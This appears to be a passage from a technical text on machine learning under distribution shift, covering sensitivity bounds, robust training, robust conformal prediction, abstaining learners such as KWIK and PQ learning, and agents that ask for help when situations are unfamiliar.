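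Past shifts are one source. Suppose a company has moved its model to ten hospitals and later collected enough labels to calculate G for each. If the next hospital is effectively a random draw from the same population, the chance that its G exceeds all ten earlier values is at most 1 in 11. The replication projects mentioned earlier support a similar approach, since the size of the visible shift in the inputs helped predict a limit on the invisible shift.

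Experts may know roughly how common an outcome is, even if they cannot guess G. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) use this knowledge in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*. They assume that one unknown factor multiplies the odds of the outcome at every input. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the factorizable joint shift discussed earlier, and each assumed prevalence determines one value of the factor.

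Steingrimsson and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted death within ten years for heart patients who had surgery. The labelled patients had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target population was the patients who had joined. In the labelled group, 18.6% had died, and the researchers considered prevalences in the target population from half to twice that figure, which correspond to factors between about 0.39 and 3.5. The model's estimated Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25, which is better than the model's score at the pessimistic end.

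Even an exactly known prevalence leaves some error if the factor is not the same everywhere. After the wiring fault, 60% of the deployed machines have a fault. A developer who knew this figure would calculate a factor of 2.2 and an error rate of 37%. The true error rate is 40%, because the wiring changed the odds only for unlit machines.

A small labelled sample from deployment also limits G, though not tightly. If 738 labels showed exactly the same fault rates as in training, sampling error would still allow the odds of a mistake to be 2.4 times as high as in training for lit machines and 1.3 times as high for unlit ones. The same labels would give this model's overall error rate to within 5 points, so the limit on G is more useful for judging other models or later deployments.

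When labels are expensive, a developer can use the range to decide which ones to buy. At G = 2, the unlit machines account for 87% of the range's width. If she learned that their fault rate was still exactly 30%, the range would shrink from 15%–39% to 24%–27%. Mansouri similarly ranks missing labels by how much uncertainty about the tail risk each would remove per unit of cost. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was known, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random.

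Instead of choosing G, a developer can also report the value of G at which her decision would change. If the operator can tolerate an error rate of 30%, that value is about 1.3. The people who know the factory can then discuss whether a 30% rise in the odds of error is plausible, which is easier than judging whether covariate shift holds.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same kind of limit during training. The developer defines a set U of distributions that she might meet in deployment, and chooses the parameters θ that minimise the highest risk over that set:

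minimise over θ the largest value of E_Q[ℓ(x, y; θ)] among all Q in U

Group DRO, which appeared in the comparison of causal predictors, is a version in which U contains the training environments and their mixtures.

Suppose the warning-light model predicts the probability of a fault, and the developer scores it by squared error. With G = 2, the true fault rate of unlit machines could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is 46%, the end of the range nearest to 50%. For lit machines, that prediction is 82%.

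| Method | Prediction, light on | Prediction, light off | Brier score if covariate shift holds | Brier score in the worst case for G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 30% | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| Robust training, G = 2 | 82% | 46% | 0.201 | 0.224 |

Robust training raises the loss by 0.021 if covariate shift holds and lowers it by 0.021 in the worst case. With G = 6, the possible fault rates for unlit machines include 50%, so the robust prediction is 50% and an unlit light no longer gives the operator useful information. The set has to be large enough to cover the actual shift but small enough to keep the predictions useful.

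### Prediction sets that allow for concept shift

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) states that weighted conformal prediction assumes p(y|x) is unchanged. Robust conformal prediction instead allows the distribution of scores, such as the sizes of the model's errors, to change by a limited amount.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a guarantee of this kind developed by Cauchois and colleagues. The developer considers every score distribution within a distance r of the one she observed, and picks a cut-off that gives the desired coverage for all of them. The calculation is simple when r is a total variation distance. An interval that covers 95% of training cases covers at least 95% − r of deployment cases, so to guarantee 90% coverage she sets the cut-off at the (90% + r) percentile of the recorded errors.

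If those errors are normally distributed, the intervals are 19% longer at r = 5% and 41% longer at r = 8%. At r = 10%, the interval has to include every possible output. Another version, by Aolaritei and colleagues, uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows all the scores to move a little and a small share to move any distance.

The limit r covers any kind of shift, but a change in the inputs alone can use it up. For example, when the share of lit lights falls from 50% to 25%, the total variation distance is 0.25. To keep visible changes from counting against r, a developer can first weight the scores for the shift in the inputs and then add a margin h for the change in p(y|x). The argument is the same as for the error rate, with "the interval misses the output" in place of "the prediction is wrong".

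Longer intervals have practical drawbacks. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) studies a controller that predicts where a system is heading and triggers a safety override if any trajectory in its prediction set would break a rule. Enlarging the set preserves coverage under a moderate shift, but it can also trigger unnecessary overrides.

Much recent work tries to make worst-case guarantees less conservative. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that a worst-case method must allow for a deployment in which every case comes from the hardest group, even if real deployments mix groups. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) reports that newer methods train the model to balance coverage against the size of its prediction sets, but that the effect of such shifts on coverage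 at individual inputs remains poorly understood. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that if the shift can be of any kind, no algorithm can certify the cut-offs for each class from unlabelled inputs alone, but a labelled audit of the deployment data can certify them.

### Learners that can decline to answer

A model that may decline to predict on some inputs does not need a range wide enough to cover its worst guesses. Several frameworks let a learner abstain but still require it to be useful. All allow the inputs to change almost arbitrarily but keep an assumption about the labels.

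| Framework | What the learner receives | What it returns | Guarantee | Assumption about labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK ("knows what it knows") | Inputs one at a time, with feedback after each "I don't know" | A prediction or "I don't know" | With high probability every prediction is accurate, and the number of "I don't know" answers is limited | One fixed rule from a known family |
| PQ learning | Labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs | A classifier and the set of inputs it will answer | Few mistakes in deployment and few rejections of training inputs | The same rule, from a known family, in training and deployment |
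| Testable learning with distribution shift | Labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs | A classifier, or a refusal to provide one | Any classifier it provides has low deployment error, and it provides one if the inputs have not shifted | The same rule in both, or one classifier in the family that does well on both |

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for systems whose own decisions affect which inputs they meet next. In the paper's example, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features, with fixed but unknown weights. Suppose the learner has observed that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that a road with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. But no linear combination of the first two roads gives [0, 0, 1], so for that road the learner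 returns "I don't know" and then observes the cost. With d features and no noise, it returns "I don't know" at most d times, whatever order the roads come in.

Avoiding a few mistakes can require a great many abstentions. Suppose the correct label is 1 when certain of n yes-or-no inputs are all "yes", and 0 otherwise. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For n = 40, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

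The guarantee of accuracy also depends on the family containing the true rule. Suppose the family is straight lines and the true rule is y = x². Only the line y = x fits the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1, so the learner doesn't abstain at x = 2. It predicts 2, but the correct output is 4.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

KWIK learners need feedback during deployment. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, replace the feedback with a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. They write P and Q for the training and deployment input distributions, hence PQ learning. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

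1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rival.

With n training examples, n deployment inputs and a family of VC dimension d, the rate of deployment mistakes plus the rate of rejected training inputs is at most of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. No method can do better in general. Without a shift, the standard error bound is of order d/n, so allowing a shift slows learning but no longer makes it impossible.

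The limit on the rejection rate in deployment depends on how much the input distribution shifts. The rate is at most the rejection rate in training plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. In the earlier two-point example, one cut-off gives the deployment point the same label as the training point and another gives it the opposite label, so Rejectron rightly rejects every deployment input.

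*Certify or Refuse* (2026) calculates how much unfamiliar input a useful guarantee can tolerate. Suppose a model has to answer at least a share β of deployment cases with an error rate of at most α among its answers, and is perfect on inputs within the training support. A certificate is possible only if the share of inputs outside the support is at most

1 − (1 − α)β

For α = 5% and β = 80%, this limit is 24%. The model can correctly answer 76% of cases and guess on another 4%. More data would not raise the limit.

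Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly assume the same labelling rule in training and deployment. They consider this reasonable for detecting illegal images if the law depends only on the image, but a change in the law would change the rule. The rule must also belong to the family, which covariate shift does not ensure. In the earlier example with alternating training and deployment points, Rejectron with a family of cut-offs would reject only the first deployment point and mislabel the other five.

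Suppose no classifier in the family is perfect, but one has an error rate of at most η on both distributions. Then, for any method, the combined rate of errors and rejections can be as high as order √η. With η = 1%, that is around 10%, ignoring constants. Rejections can also be more frequent for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning to classify faces when the training data contain few dark-skinned people, and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

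Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduce the computation needed for PQ learning but keep the same assumption about the labels. Their algorithm groups inputs by predicted class, trains classifiers to recognise deployment inputs within each group, and rejects those clearly unlike the training inputs. It needs a subroutine for learning with label noise in only one direction, a task they prove is exactly as hard as PQ learning.

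### Testing the inputs before providing a classifier

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner refuse the whole deployment instead of individual inputs. One of its methods compares moments, here averages of products of up to k input features. If the deployment moments differ too much from those of the training distribution, the learner refuses. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign.

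The method works for families whose classifiers lie between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average stays nearly the same in deployment when the moments match. Errors that were small on the training inputs therefore stay small. With 100 features and k = 4, the method compares about 4.6 million moments, but for families such as decision trees this still takes far less computation than the known methods of calculating the distance d used by Ben-David and colleagues.

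"Testable" here refers only to the inputs, and the test does not check whether the labelling rule has changed. If the rule may have changed, the guarantee is that the error is at most of order λ plus a small term, where λ is the smallest combined training and deployment risk of any classifier in the family. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term of this order. When the hospital redefines a tumour, the images do not change, so the test passes. But λ is at least 10%, because every classifier is wrong about the affected images under either the old definition or the new one. The guarantee still holds, but the developer cannot calculate the bound without deployment labels.

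A guarantee can include an explicit margin for changes in the labeling rule. If each deployment label departs from the training rule with probability at most h, a learner whose error is guaranteed to be at most ε under an unchanged rule has an error of at most ε + h, but choosing h remains a problem.

### Agents that ask for help

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes attempts to build and analyse agents that act cautiously or ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations, as Amodei and colleagues wanted.

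In one experiment, an agent was trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right end, and it learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. Running right and reaching the coin both fit the training data, so the researchers let the agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. Handing over control whenever the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked moderately well, as did handing it over with a fixed probability at each step. Standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut suggests that moving a small coin is a subtler change than those detectors usually face.

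Language models can also abandon a task. Plaut and colleagues ran 12 of them on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and added an instruction to quit if they could not rule out harm. On a scale from 0 to 3, graded by a language model, average safety scores rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused all of the gain.

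Plaut also reports theorems for agents whose mistakes can be irreversible. An agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, assuming that knowledge transfers between similar situations. An agent without a mentor can fall back on a safe default action and explore gradually outwards from familiar situations, assuming that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. Both results also assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. An agent that instead judged similarity by the general appearance of a CoinRun level would treat a level with a moved coin as familiar and would not ask for help.
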